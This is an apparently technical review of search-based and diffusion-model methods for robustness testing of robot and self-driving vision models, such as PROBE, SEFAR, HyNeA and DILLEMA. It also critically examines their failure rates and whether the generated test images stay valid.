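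The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot arm that takes old laptops apart for refurbishing. It uses object detection to find the screws, and a mistake can damage the laptop. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) built a search called PROBE to test three of the institute's detectors.

PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour, roughly like coloured light, near the labelled objects. Seven numbers define the patch: two for its centre, one for its radius, one for how gradually it fades, and three for the amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour value can change by at most 48 on a scale of 0 to 255. The objects do not move, so the original labels still apply.

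The search tries to reduce the detector's confidence in its correct detections, the overlap between its rectangles and the true ones, and the size and strength of the patch. It uses a *genetic algorithm*, which maintains a population of 40 patches, combines and slightly alters them to make new ones, and keeps those with the best trade-offs among these three goals. Over 500 generations, it tests 20,000 patches on a single image. Isaku and colleagues ran the search ten times on each of 802 images and had random search test the same number of patches.

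PROBE's patches caused failures in 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of cases for the three detectors, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for random search. Its successful patches were also smaller or fainter. The percentages cover all the patches the searches produced, including some so faint that they were unlikely to cause a failure, and are not the robot's failure rate in the workshop. The images also came from the detectors' own training data, so performance on unfamiliar laptops could be worse.

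The team used 25 separate images to test whether patches designed for one detector also defeat the others. The basic detector was trained only on pictures of black screws. The second detector's training images also included objects that are not screws, and the third's included screw fixtures.

| Patches designed for | Failures of basic detector | Failures of non-screw detector | Failures of fixture detector |
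|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| Non-screw detector | 29.8% | 37.3% | 2.4% |
| Fixture detector | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.2% |

Transfer between the detectors is very asymmetric. Patches designed for the fixture detector defeated the basic detector in 18.4% of cases, more often than they defeated the fixture detector itself. Patches designed for the basic detector defeated the fixture detector in 0.8% of cases. Much of this difference is probably due to the general weakness of the basic detector, since even patches from a random search on the fixture detector made the basic detector fail in 13.2% of cases.

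This matters when developers replace a model. A new search finds patches that defeat the fixture detector in 15.2% of cases, but developers who tested it only on patches that had defeated the basic detector would see almost no failures and might conclude that they had solved the problem. Developers need to repeat the search for each new version, although old failures are still worth keeping as tests.

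Isaku and colleagues also applied metamorphic testing to the patches that caused no outright failure. Of these patches, 17.8% shifted the basic detector's confidence by more than 0.05, compared with about 1% for the fixture detector. The fixture detector had the fewest training images of the three, 419, but the widest range of artificial alterations to them, including cropping and rotation. This variety may be why it was more stable, although the detectors differed in other ways too.

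### Building the scene in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester does not need a seed image. Software draws the scene from a three-dimensional model that contains every object's position, so it can label the image automatically. The tester can also thicken the fog and leave everything else unchanged.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used this control to study a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They worked with the driving simulator CARLA and five object detectors trained on ordinary photographs.

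They derived the pass mark from the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. For a dry road they set this distance at 25.55 metres. By then the average of the five detectors' scores for the stop sign had to reach 0.75, and it had to stay there as the car came closer.

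The first set of tests covered every combination of three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction, with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added altered signs and obstacles such as trees. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, and obstructions reduced it further.

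Single runs show how the factors combine. With an unobstructed sign in clear weather, the average score passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. When the team changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture in the same weather, the score was only about 0.40 at 25.55 metres. Adding dense fog and a low sun reduced it to 0.02, and the detectors did not recognise the sign reliably until the car was 11 or 12 metres away. With the sun directly ahead but no fog, the altered sign still scored about 0.40, which suggests that the fog caused most of the drop. However, the team described this sun as causing severe glare, even though they set it ten degrees below the horizon, an angle they treat as night elsewhere.

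The pass mark is also too lenient in the rain. By the formula above, a car on wet asphalt needs 50.72 metres to stop from this speed, but Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road distance in every scenario. A rainy run in which the detectors recognised the sign at 30 metres would count as a success, even though the car could not stop in time.

CARLA's images are not photorealistic. Its weather is simplified and its cameras produce no motion blur at speed. The detectors did well in clear simulated weather, so the artificial look cannot fully explain their failures, but simulated fog may still affect them differently from real fog. The team also ran a small test with a real car and a person partly blocking a stop sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average score was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. This agrees with the results for simulated obstructions, but it does not validate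 the fog results, and a person drove the car throughout.

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten weather settings with three values each would need 59,049 scenarios before adding any obstacles. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies use random sampling or search.

### Why search and random sampling answer different questions

A search looks for any setting within the allowed range that makes the model fail. Random sampling estimates the share of settings that make it fail, if the tester draws the settings from a stated distribution and counts all the results.

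Suppose a model fails in one combination of fog and sun angle that makes up 0.1% of all settings. A thousand random tests have a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A good search may find it within a few hundred tests by following the decline in the model's confidence. But the search may then test that combination repeatedly, so the share of its tests that fail does not measure how rare the combination is.

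The random searches used as comparisons above are easily confused with random sampling. Wang and colleagues drew settings at random but reported only the most damaging one, so their figures describe a worst case. Averaging the results over all the settings they tested would have estimated a typical result.

A reliability estimate also requires the test distribution to follow the operational profile, and the CARLA scenarios don't follow it. A third of the first set used the densest fog setting, so the share of failed runs would be a poor estimate of risk in places where the weather is usually clear.

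Testers can combine the two methods by searching for a damaging setting and then sampling at random around it to see how widely the model fails. A failure at only one precise tint and brightness may hardly ever occur in use, but the robot will probably soon encounter one that spans a wide band of ordinary evening light.

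## Generating test images with diffusion models

Transforming an image with a formula cannot turn a car into a truck, recombination pastes in cars without shadows, and simulated images look artificial. Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, let the tester describe a change in words and get an image that looks like a photograph.

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, software adds random noise to a picture in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In a text-guided model, a written prompt such as "a street in snow" influences every step. An editing model also receives an existing picture and an instruction, such as "make the car blue". It usually redraws the whole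 picture with the original as a guide, so parts that the instruction does not mention can change too.

### One generator for each precondition

RBT4DNN, the method that states requirements in words, uses a diffusion model to make new images that meet a precondition. It has four steps:

1. Label the training images with glossary terms. For driving images, software derives the terms from a graph of the objects in the scene. For photographs of animals, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question for each term, such as whether the animal has feathers.
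2. Select the images that meet a requirement's precondition and use them to fine-tune a generator, with the words of the precondition as the caption of every image.
3. Give the tuned generator the same words as a prompt and sample as many images as needed, each from different random noise.
4. Run the model under test on these images and check each output against the postcondition.

Mozumder and colleagues started from Flux, an image generator with 12 billion adjustable values. Retraining all of these values would take a lot of computation, so they kept them fixed and trained a small add-on for each requirement. Each add-on for a driving requirement took about 80 minutes to train on a single graphics processor. They also tried sharing one add-on among several requirements, but in tests on handwritten digits, its images met the preconditions less often than those from separate add-ons.

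Giving the precondition to Flux without tuning would be simpler, but the images are less similar to the training images. For the following-distance requirement, the untuned model's images did show vehicles ahead, but some cars were driving in the wrong direction and the camera height seemed to vary between images. A model trained on pictures from a fixed windscreen camera could fail on such images because of the viewpoint. The difference was measured with a score that falls as the generated images become more similar to the training images. Tuning lowered it from 0.149 to 0.036 for this requirement, and by an average of 75% across the digit and driving requirements. The gain was much smaller for portraits, probably because Flux had already learned from a great many faces.

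They tested 23 requirements on four image collections: six for handwritten digits, six for portraits, seven for simulated driving and four for photographs of animals. For each requirement they generated 1,000 images and repeated the experiment ten times.

Classifiers trained to check the precondition found that 91.9% of the images in the first three collections, which account for 19 requirements, met it. The average for driving was only 82.3%. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, but some of these failures were invalid because the generator had placed a vehicle closer than the precondition allowed. On the animal photographs, three leading classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. These tests were lenient, since any kind of bird was a correct answer for a bird.

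Some failures exposed a problem with the requirement or the image rather than the model. One driving requirement is that the car shall decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The model violated it very often, but in the failing images that Mozumder and colleagues inspected, the light was far down the road. They suggest that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres. In another test, all three animal classifiers labelled a generated image of a moth on a daisy as a flower. The image contains both, so it is debatable whether this is an error.

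RBT4DNN has two limitations that matter for semantic robustness. First, its generators closely reproduce the mix of features in the images they learn from, so they are unlikely to produce a dust storm if the collection has none. Second, every image is new, so if the perception model fails on a picture of a blue truck under a grey sky, the tester has no matching picture with just one feature changed to help find out whether the colour, the truck or the sky caused the failure.

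### How SEFAR narrows down a failure

SEFAR addresses both limitations by editing seed images. The tester supplies the model, a requirement, a set of images on which the model meets that requirement, and the trees of features that should not matter.

Take the requirement that the car must not accelerate towards a vehicle within 10 metres in its lane. In the first round, SEFAR asks the editor to change the vehicle in front in any way. It runs the driving model on the results and keeps every pair of images in which the edit led to acceleration. The procedure for one round, in plain pseudocode, is:

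```
PERTURB AND CHECK
for each feature f chosen for this round:
    failures[f] = empty list
    for each seed image x:
        repeat J times:
            y = edit x so that only f changes
            if the model's output on y breaks the postcondition:
                add the pair (x, y) to failures[f]
return failures
```

Instructing the editor to edit an image "so that only f changes" does not guarantee that only f will change. Mozumder and colleagues use the editor Qwen-Image-Edit. For each feature, ChatGPT writes the instruction and a *negative prompt*, which lists changes the editor should avoid.

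The tester now has a collection of image pairs but does not yet know what they have in common. One edit may have produced a blue truck and another a green saloon. SEFAR therefore gives each pair to a vision-language model and asks what is different:

```
DETECT VIOLATING FEATURES
for each feature f with failures:
    descriptions = empty list
    for each failing pair (x, y) from f or a broader feature above it:
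        known = ask which listed subfeatures of f changed
        new = if the tree is open, ask what else about f changed
        changes[y] = known and new together
        add changes[y] to descriptions
    clusters = group the descriptions by meaning
    for each of the k largest clusters:
        report its feature and the failing images that belong to it
```

Grouping is necessary because the vision-language model may describe the same change as "vehicle color", "color of the vehicle" or "car color". Another neural network converts each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to group the phrases. A cluster's size is the number of image pairs it covers.

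SEFAR uses the largest clusters to choose the next round of edits. In the example, the analysis points to colour and type, so SEFAR returns to the original seeds and makes one set of edits that changes only the colour and another that changes only the type. It then moves on to particular colours, including teal, which the tester had not listed. SEFAR can drop features that caused no failures and postpone those that caused few. It stops when it reaches the bottom of the trees or a limit the tester has set.

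SEFAR discovers unlisted features this way. In tests that varied the background, it found lighting, the density of trees, buildings and traffic light poles. For the NASA rover, it found tree shadows. After edits to the shadows, the rover's model failed to label traffic cones correctly in some images.

A large cluster does not show that its feature is especially harmful, because the second procedure uses only failures. Suppose the editor paints 800 cars blue and 50 green, and the model fails on 10% of the blue cars and 40% of the green ones. That gives 80 failures with blue cars and 20 with green ones, so blue forms the larger cluster even though green is four times as likely to cause a failure. Something similar may have happened in an example from Mozumder and colleagues, where the cluster for blue covered 69% of the image pairs. When they tested each colour separately, blue vehicles caused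 failures in 11.3% of tests and green ones in 39.7%. The separate tests are therefore essential for measuring how often the model fails when a feature is present.

The separate tests also partly check the vision-language model. If it wrongly reports a change to the trees, deliberately editing the trees should produce few failures. But SEFAR will never test a feature if the model misses the change to it. Mozumder and colleagues measured how often the edits kept the precondition and how often the tests failed, but do not report how often the model named the changes correctly.

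### Three robots and a thousand edits per feature

Mozumder and colleagues tried SEFAR on three collections:

- The driving images are those of RBT4DNN, with the same seven requirements. SEFAR's introduction describes them as real-world data, but they come from one town in the CARLA simulator.
- An experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center took the second set of images on campus roads and paths. Its object detector must label a traffic cone or a pedestrian in the rover's path.
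- The Mars images are greyscale photographs from AI4Mars, in which the model must identify big rocks.

For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues took 100 seed images and edited each one ten times per feature, which gave 1,000 tests. Only the Mars seeds are original photographs. The driving seeds come from RBT4DNN's tuned generators. The campus rover had recorded long runs of almost identical frames, few of which met the preconditions, so they tuned generators for it as well. A driving test is therefore two steps away from the CARLA simulator, because one diffusion model imitates the simulator's images and another edits the imitations.

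Ten edits of the same seed are also less informative than one edit each of ten different seeds. If a seed shows a vehicle that the driving model can barely detect, the model may fail on all ten edits for that reason. The 1,000 results therefore give a less precise estimate than 1,000 unrelated images would.

According to the automatic checks, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition. The average was 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the campus rover and 99.7% for Mars.

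### Which changes caused failures

On average, 16.3% of SEFAR's tests revealed a failure, but the rates for individual features vary so much that the average leaves out most of what the tests found.

| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate: vehicle within 10 m, in front, same lane | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
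| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate: green light, no vehicle within 10 m ahead | Any part of the background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left: car in the leftmost lane, not in an intersection | Any part of the background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Do not steer left: vehicle within 7 m in the lane to the left | Any part of the background | 85.6% |
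| Label big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

The model passed nearly nine in ten tests with blue vehicles, although Mozumder and colleagues describe blue as "consistently" leading to failures. The failures are still serious because in each one the model accelerated towards a vehicle at close range, even though it had handled the original image correctly.

The 16.3% average covers seven combinations of requirement and image change. Mozumder and colleagues excluded five others that caused no failures: background changes for four of the seven driving requirements, and changes to the surface of Mars for the rock requirement. If the average gives each combination equal weight, counting the excluded ones as zero would lower it to about 9.5%. They disclose the exclusions, but quoting 16.3% as the model's overall failure rate would overstate that rate.

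The Mars weather tests show why a broad edit without failures is weak evidence of robustness. When Mozumder and colleagues prompted the editor to change the weather in any way, the model passed all the tests, but most of the edited images showed strong winds, which were harmless. When they prompted it specifically for dust storms, 2.4% of the tests failed. If they had followed SEFAR's rule and dropped weather after the first round, they would have missed these failures. They made an exception for weather but not for the other five combinations, so some of those may also contain a harmful change that the editor rarely made.

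### Lighting, poles and combined effects

Under one steering requirement, a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left unless it is in an intersection. Changing the lighting made the driving model break this requirement in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic light pole did so in 26.7%, and making both changes did so in 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes increase the model's vulnerability.

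The model clearly fails more often when both features change. The question is whether each change makes the other more harmful, or whether two changes simply provide two chances to fail. Suppose lighting and poles cause failures independently of each other. The probability that at least one of them causes a failure is then

1 − (1 − 0.291) × (1 − 0.267) = 0.480

or 48.0%. The measured rate is only 3.3 percentage points higher, and with 1,000 tests per rate, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The shared seeds make the estimate less certain still.

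The calculation is valid only if lighting and poles cause failures independently of each other. If the same fragile seeds failed under both changes, we would expect a combined rate much closer to 29%, and 51.3% would be strong evidence of an interaction. The tester cannot tell these cases apart from the overall rates and would have to compare the results seed by seed, looking for seeds that pass under each change alone but fail under both together.

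Combining features does not always raise the failure rate. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, compared with 39.7% for green vehicles overall. A truck fills more of the image, so the model may detect it more easily even in an unfamiliar colour.

The named features also leave much of the steering problem unexplained. When the editor could change any part of the background, the model failed in 90.3% of tests, far more often than with lighting and poles together. Free edits change many things at once, and some of the harmful changes may be missing from the feature tree.

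### Optimising an image towards a failure

SEFAR edits an image and then checks how the model responds. HyNeA, presented in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's response to shape the image.

HyNeA begins with random noise and generates an ordinary picture, for example of a pizza. It then chooses a wrong answer and adjusts the generator until the model under test gives that answer. The original generator stays fixed. The adjustments take place in an attached copy of some of its layers, which initially has no effect on the picture. At each step, HyNeA tries to reduce

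*L* = *D*(*x*′, *x*₀) + *E*(*N*(*x*′), *t*)

where *x*₀ is the first picture, *x*′ the current one, *N* the model under test and *t* the chosen wrong answer. *D* measures how much the pixels have changed. *E* falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The first term therefore holds the picture close to the original while the second pushes it towards a failure. HyNeA works out how a small change in each adjustable value would affect *L* and moves all of them in a helpful direction, which requires access to the internals of the model under test. SEFAR needs only its outputs.

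Weissl and colleagues used HyNeA to generate 100 pictures for each of three classifiers of everyday objects and animals, and 50 road scenes for an object detector. HyNeA caused a misclassification every time. It needed about six runs of the object detector per road scene, compared with 232 for GIFTbench, an older method that adds noise inside the generator. Each road scene still took nearly two minutes on average, because most of the computation goes into calculating the adjustments.

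As with any search, this success rate does not measure how often the models fail in use. HyNeA can also succeed by changing the object itself. Twenty people judged samples of the object and animal pictures and found the original object still present in 78.7% of cases on average. Nobody did the same check for the road scenes, where HyNeA tried to make the detector misidentify things such as cars.

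HyNeA can find failures that no list of features would have suggested, but it produces an image without explaining the failure. SEFAR may need thousands of edits to find a pattern, but it gives developers a description, such as "green vehicle in front", that can guide them in collecting new training images. It is unclear whether training on such images would repair the model. SEFAR reports no gain from retraining on the failures it finds, and Weissl and colleagues leave retraining to future work.

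### Did the editor change the style as well?

SEFAR attributes each failure to the feature that the editor was instructed to change, but in the driving tests a change in image style could also be the cause. The driving model was trained on CARLA's images, which have simple textures and clean light, and the seeds imitate that style. The editor is built to produce photorealistic pictures, so when it turns a car green, it may also make the road rougher, soften the shadows or alter the colours of the whole scene. The model could then fail because the image no longer looks like CARLA, and SEFAR would wrongly attribute the failure to the car's colour.

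Changes of image style can affect driving models. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to restyle 2,304 real driving scenes, for example as heavy snow, an old photograph or a toy-like version of CARLA, while trying to keep every road, lane and vehicle in the same position. They then tested three planning models, which turn camera images into a path for the car, on styles absent from the models' training data. The models' driving scores fell by 5.8%, 7.9% and 10.1%.

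To test a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced each planner's image-processing component with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on a much wider range of pictures. Scores then fell by only 1% or less on the same restyled images, so the images must still have contained most of the information needed for driving. The results show that a change of style alone can make a planner drive worse, but they are indirect evidence about SEFAR because Wang and colleagues restyled real photographs and used a different editor and different driving models.

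Editors can also change the content of a scene by accident. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) gives an example of a generator without enough guidance altering the lane markings when it was meant to change only the road's appearance. Careful prompts are a common precaution. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposed each edit to a camera image, but the researchers wrote the image editor's general instructions by hand to minimise unrelated changes. SEFAR uses negative prompts for the same purpose, but using a prompt does not verify that the editor followed it.

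Some of SEFAR's own results count against style as the main cause. The same editor produced the green and blue vehicles from the same kind of instruction, yet green caused three and a half times as many failures as blue. A general shift towards photorealism should affect both colours about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference. The Mars seeds were already real photographs, and two of the three kinds of weather caused no failures.

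The background results are harder to interpret. Four of the seven driving requirements survived every background edit, but this doesn't rule out a harmful change of style, because such a change could affect only the other three. The three that failed require the car to accelerate or forbid it to steer left. The four that passed forbid it to accelerate, require it to slow down, or forbid it to steer right. A model that responded to any redrawn background by braking a little and steering a little to the left would fail exactly those three and pass the other four. The steering tests allow no margin, so even a tiny movement to the left would count as a failure.

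This is a conjecture based on the pattern of results. If it is correct, the high failure rates for three requirements come from a single weakness, which could be a response to the editor's style as easily as to trees or buildings. In the failures with green vehicles, the model accelerated when it should not have. These failures do not fit the pattern, so they are better evidence that the named feature matters.

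A simple control experiment would help settle the question. The tester could have the editor redraw each seed unchanged, or repaint a white car white, and run the model on the results. If the model failed on 2% of the white cars and 40% of the green ones, the colour would be the likely cause. If it instead failed on 35% of the white cars, most of the failures would come from the editing itself. SEFAR reports no such control, so it does not rule out a change of style as a cause of its driving failures.

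## Whether a failed test shows a fault in the model

Controlling for image style would rule out one misleading cause of failure, but the edit may still have changed the right answer, the image may be unrealistic, or the test oracle may be wrong.

Editing an image can change the right answer. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) used several programs to generate variations on a picture of the house number 5. One of the results looks like a 1 to people, but the expected answer is still 5, so a classifier that correctly answers "1" fails the test.

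An inspection company edited a photograph of power-line equipment in South Korea to imitate a Canadian winter. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one version that is unrealistic because the snowflakes make no sense in the scene. If a model fails on this image, that is poor evidence about how the model would perform in a real Canadian winter.

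SEFAR's green-light requirement is an example of a wrong oracle. The car must accelerate if a green light controls its lane and no vehicle is close ahead, but Mozumder and colleagues found that the light is not clearly visible in some seed images. If the driving model holds its speed on an edited version of one of these images, the oracle reports a failure, even though the image contains no clear signal to accelerate.

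### How people judge validity

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the model is meant to use. They distinguish validity from realism, because a heavily altered picture of a dog may look absurd and still obviously show a dog. For a safety test, the image must also be realistic enough for the robot's intended use, and the expected answer must still be correct.

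In one study, 220 crowd workers were asked what they saw in images from five test generators. Each image had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. Two workers judged each image, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. For a generator called Sinvad, people recognised 90% of the remaining images as house numbers, but only 9% of these still showed a 5, so the classifier was right not to answer 5 for the other 91%. Generators that make only small pixel changes can preserve the label much more often. One of them, DLFuzz, did so in 99% of its valid handwritten digits, though such changes produce little that is new.

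An image can be recognisable and still have the wrong label, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025) scores the two properties separately. Weissl and colleagues also had people rate realism and counted how often they were unsure whether the original object was still there. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged images that had changed a classifier's answer, without knowing how each image was made. Keeping the generator closer to typical images raised the share they accepted, but only to 80% at the best setting for one dataset.

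### DILLEMA's two validity figures

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, let a language model decide what may change in an image. Their method has five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the seed image in words, such as "a gray car driving down a foggy street".
2. A language model receives the caption and the task of the network under test. It lists the words that could change without affecting the right answer, here "gray car" and "foggy".
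3. The language model proposes alternatives, such as "red car" and "snowy".
4. It rewrites the whole caption. Simply swapping words could produce contradictions, such as a desert covered in snow.
5. A diffusion model draws a new picture from the caption, using the edges in the seed image as a guide to where everything belongs.

The language model can choose an edit that changes the correct label. In one illustration of the method, a yellow bird becomes blue and red, and the label is "bird". But ImageNet, the dataset used for the main experiment, has separate classes for species such as the goldfinch and the indigo bunting. Changing the plumage could therefore change the correct class, and a crowd worker who knows little about birds might not notice.

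Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 test images from 25 seeds in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier ResNet18 misclassified 53.29% of them, compared with 5.26% of the original test images. To check validity, they showed samples to crowd workers, five per image, and kept a judgement if at least four agreed. People correctly classified 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images. Among 100 images that ResNet18 had misclassified, people correctly classified 82.7%.

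The share of failures caused by invalid images matters more than the share of invalid images in the whole test set, because developers investigate failures, and invalid images tend to be more common among them. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 images, and ten no longer show the right object, so 99% of the test set is valid. If the model fails on all ten and on 40 of the valid images, one failure in five is spurious.

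DILLEMA's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 17.3% of the failures were invalid, and 53.29% of all images caused failures, then at least 9.2% of all images were invalid. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images, but the crowd workers found one. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, so the samples or the ways people judged them must have differed. Baresi and colleagues use the lower validity figure to reduce their average error rate for three classifiers from 47.0% to 38.9%, which assumes that ResNet18's figure also applies to the other two.

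They checked another 100 images made from SHIFT, a collection of simulated driving scenes. Here the network under test labels every pixel, so the people, vehicles and road all have to stay in place.

| What had to remain | Images with it | Images with a clear verdict | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 93 | 98.9% |
| Vehicles | 25 | 24 | 100% |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 13 | 84.6% |

The pedestrian figure is based on 13 images, 11 of which kept their pedestrians. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%. Leaving out the two images without a clear verdict may also inflate the figure, since people would disagree about a pedestrian who is barely recognisable.

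This uncertainty affects the most alarming driving result, that the network misclassified pedestrians 34 percentage points more often on the generated images than on the originals. If the generator replaces a pedestrian with empty road, the original label for that area is still "pedestrian", so the network is scored as wrong for correctly labelling the road. Losing two pedestrians in 13 this way would be enough to explain a substantial part of the increase, though probably not all of it.

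Baresi and colleagues then retrained the networks with the generated images. On SHIFT, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on generated images and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals. Pedestrian recognition rose from 38% to 62%. The gain on the originals is more convincing because their labels do not depend on the diffusion model. If the diffusion model removes a pedestrian but the label remains, training on that image would teach the network to detect pedestrians where there are none.

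The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Baresi and colleagues report that ResNet18's accuracy improved by 52.27% on the generated images and by 20.19% on the originals. But its accuracy on the originals was already 94.74%, so a rise of 20.19 points, or of 20.19% of that value, would take it above 100%. The figure could instead be a 20.19% reduction in the number of errors, which would lower the error rate from 5.26% to about 4.2%.

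### Automated validators

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. An *out-of-distribution detector* rejects images that differ too much from a reference collection. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. This network is trained on the same images as the model under test, so it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

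The detectors agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but agreement ranged from 11% to 100% depending on the detector, the generator and the image collection. Agreement was lowest on handwritten digits, many of them on backgrounds that were no longer completely black. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people recognised as digits. On ImageNet, the detectors accepted every image, including those in which people saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that the network learns to rebuild almost any combination of small details, even a meaningless one.

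Neither detector checks whether the label still holds. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, most of which no longer showed a 5.

Another approach is to measure how much the edited image differs from its seed. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that simple distance measures often don't match what people perceive. Ghobari and colleagues therefore combine 13 measures. Some compare pixels, and others compare features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images.

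A person first labels a sample of image pairs as valid or invalid, and a classifier learns to predict these labels from the 13 numbers. The classifier then labels the pairs it is confident about. The person labels a few of the rest, the classifier learns from these new labels, and the cycle repeats until every pair has a label. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a person labels examples where the software's predictions are uncertain.

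Ghobari and colleagues tried this on 847 photographs of power-line equipment, each edited to show rain, fog and snow at three intensities. They removed about 13% of the edited images because two labellers disagreed. Only 54.2% of the rest were valid. When people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, the method got 96% of all labels right, and when they labelled 43%, it got 99% right. These totals count the human labels as correct, so in the first case the classifier was right on about 95% of the pairs it labelled itself. It might have done worse on the disputed images, which were presumably the hardest.

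On the power-line images, the reconstruction error used by out-of-distribution detectors barely correlated with validity (0.02), while a measure that compared extracted features had a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction network needed a different design for these images. On a second dataset of very small images, their own method needed people to label 82.1% of the pairs to reach 99%, so it saved little manual labelling.

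### Rejecting the scenes a safety test needs

Safety testers look for dangerous scenes that are missing from the training images. A detector trained on those images tends to reject such scenes because they are unfamiliar.

For example, a detector trained on the Martian images might reject every generated image of a dust storm and keep those of strong winds. The failures in dust would then disappear from SEFAR's results, and the model would appear to work in all the remaining weather. Riccio and Tonella observed a similar effect with house numbers drawn in black and white. Both detectors rejected all 46 of the drawings that people recognised as house numbers.

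Some definitions of validity are circular in this way. Ghobari and colleagues cite research that counts an image as valid only if it falls within the distribution of the training data. Under that definition, no valid test could show what happens when a robot encounters something unlike its training data.

A validator that learns from human labels depends less on the training images, but it applies whatever rule the labellers followed. Ghobari and colleagues treat a white-out in heavy snow as invalid because even an expert could not find a defect in the equipment. That is sensible for an inspection that can wait until the snow stops, but a car may already be moving when the white-out begins, and its software must still respond safely. A white-out that is an invalid test for a network that looks for cracked insulators can therefore still be a valid test of whether a car stops when it cannot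 see.

Testers can still use a detector to choose which failures a person should examine first. If they let it delete images automatically, they should at least report what it deleted and check a sample of those images, especially the ones the model failed on.

### How many of SEFAR's failures could be invalid

Mozumder and colleagues report how many edited images missed an automatic check of the precondition and how many tests failed. These figures do not reveal how many of the failures came from images that missed the check, but they do set a limit. If *F* is the share of tests that failed and *B* the share with a broken precondition, then

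share of tests that failed with the precondition intact ≥ *F* − *B*

On average, 6.6% of SEFAR's edits did not pass the precondition check, and 16.3% of its tests failed. In the worst case, where the model failed on every image with a broken precondition, those images would account for 6.6 of the 16.3 percentage points, or about 40% of the failures. The other failures, 9.7% of all tests, would have occurred with the precondition intact.

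For the green-light requirement, the lower limit is much higher. When the editor could change any part of the background, 63.7% of tests failed and 15.7% of images failed the check, so at least 48% of tests failed with the precondition intact. Among the 84.3% of images that passed the check, the failure rate was at least 57%.

The limit is less helpful when failures are rare. Turning the vehicle ahead into a truck caused failures in 10.5% of tests. If these edits missed the check as often as the average driving edit, 8.7% of the time, we could be sure of a fault in the model in only 1.8% of tests.

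All these calculations assume that the check is accurate. For driving images, it relies on classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.5%, so their error rate of 5.5% is about as large as the 6.6% of edits they reject. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected green-light images and judged that the precondition still held, which suggests that the true share is above 48%. But the classifiers may also have accepted images that broke the precondition. If the check missed broken preconditions in another 5.5% of all the green-light tests, the lower limit would fall to 42.5%. The classifiers could also be less accurate on edited images than on the kind they were trained on.

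The 40% figure also depends on the two averages covering the same tests with the same weights. We cannot confirm this from the published averages, and if they cover different tests, we cannot subtract one from the other. The green-light calculation is safer because both figures come from the same 1,000 images.

A test can be invalid even when its precondition still holds. An edit to the whole background might add a pedestrian, which the requirement does not account for, and the image could be unrealistic in ways the classifiers do not check.

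### What a valid image leaves open

Even if a picture of a teal truck looks realistic, meets the precondition and has the correct expected answer, it does not show how often a robot will encounter such a truck.

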